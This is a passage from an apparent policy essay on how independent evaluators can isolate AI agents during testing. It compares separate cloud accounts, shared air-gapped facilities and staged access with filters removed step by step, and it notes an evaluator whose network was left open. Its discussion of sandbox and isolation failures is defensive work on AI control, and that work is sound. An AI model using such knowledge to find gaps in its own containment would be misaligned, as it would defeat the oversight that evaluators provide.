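The objection is strongest against dedicated hosts and disconnected facilities, and weaker against the separate account, which an evaluator can rent by the hour and mostly automate. Much of the software is free. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, gave up its own framework after a three-month trial of AISI's. AISI quotes Apollo as citing "features which would take us months to build ourselves", including secure sandboxes for agents. Small evaluators also tend to need fewer runs, and with 100 runs, even the layers with common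 causes fail together only 1% of the time.

Money also doesn't guarantee good isolation. Irregular raised $80 million in September 2025, according to ComplexDiscovery, and its network was still open by mistake a few months later. The check that would have caught much of the problem costs almost nothing. A small evaluator also needs somebody to watch the runs and stop them, which free software can't provide, and on short deadlines that may be the larger expense.

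For tests that need a stricter design, evaluators could share a facility. An organisation that tests four models a year, for two weeks each, would leave its own facility idle for 44 weeks, so six such organisations could take turns using one. A government institute or a university could run it, so that the evaluators wouldn't depend on the developers they are assessing. But sharing brings back some of the problems of a cloud. One mistake in the facility would affect every user's tests, and the operator would have to rebuild the machines between users so that nothing an agent leaves behind can reach the next one. Developers of secret models would also have to trust the operator with the weights, or accept a guarded connection to their own servers and give up the full air gap.

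Staged access is easier to arrange. The developer first provides the model with its filters on and removes them once the evaluator shows that its environment passes an agreed set of connection tests. Until then, the evaluator could send its tasks to the developer and watch them run there. *Secure third party access to frontier AI* (2026), from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, offers a starting point in its Access–Risk Matrix. The matrix lists the risks of giving outside evaluators access to closed models, their severity and possible controls, though RUSI says the lists are not exhaustive.

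The early stages yield less because the filters are still on, and an evaluator that hands over its tasks gives the developer a chance to train on them. A developer could also use security as an excuse to keep a critical evaluator waiting at the first stage. Publishing the conditions for each stage in advance, and meeting them in its own tests, would make this harder. Anthropic has done part of this by publishing the practices it asks of its partners, and it says it follows them internally.
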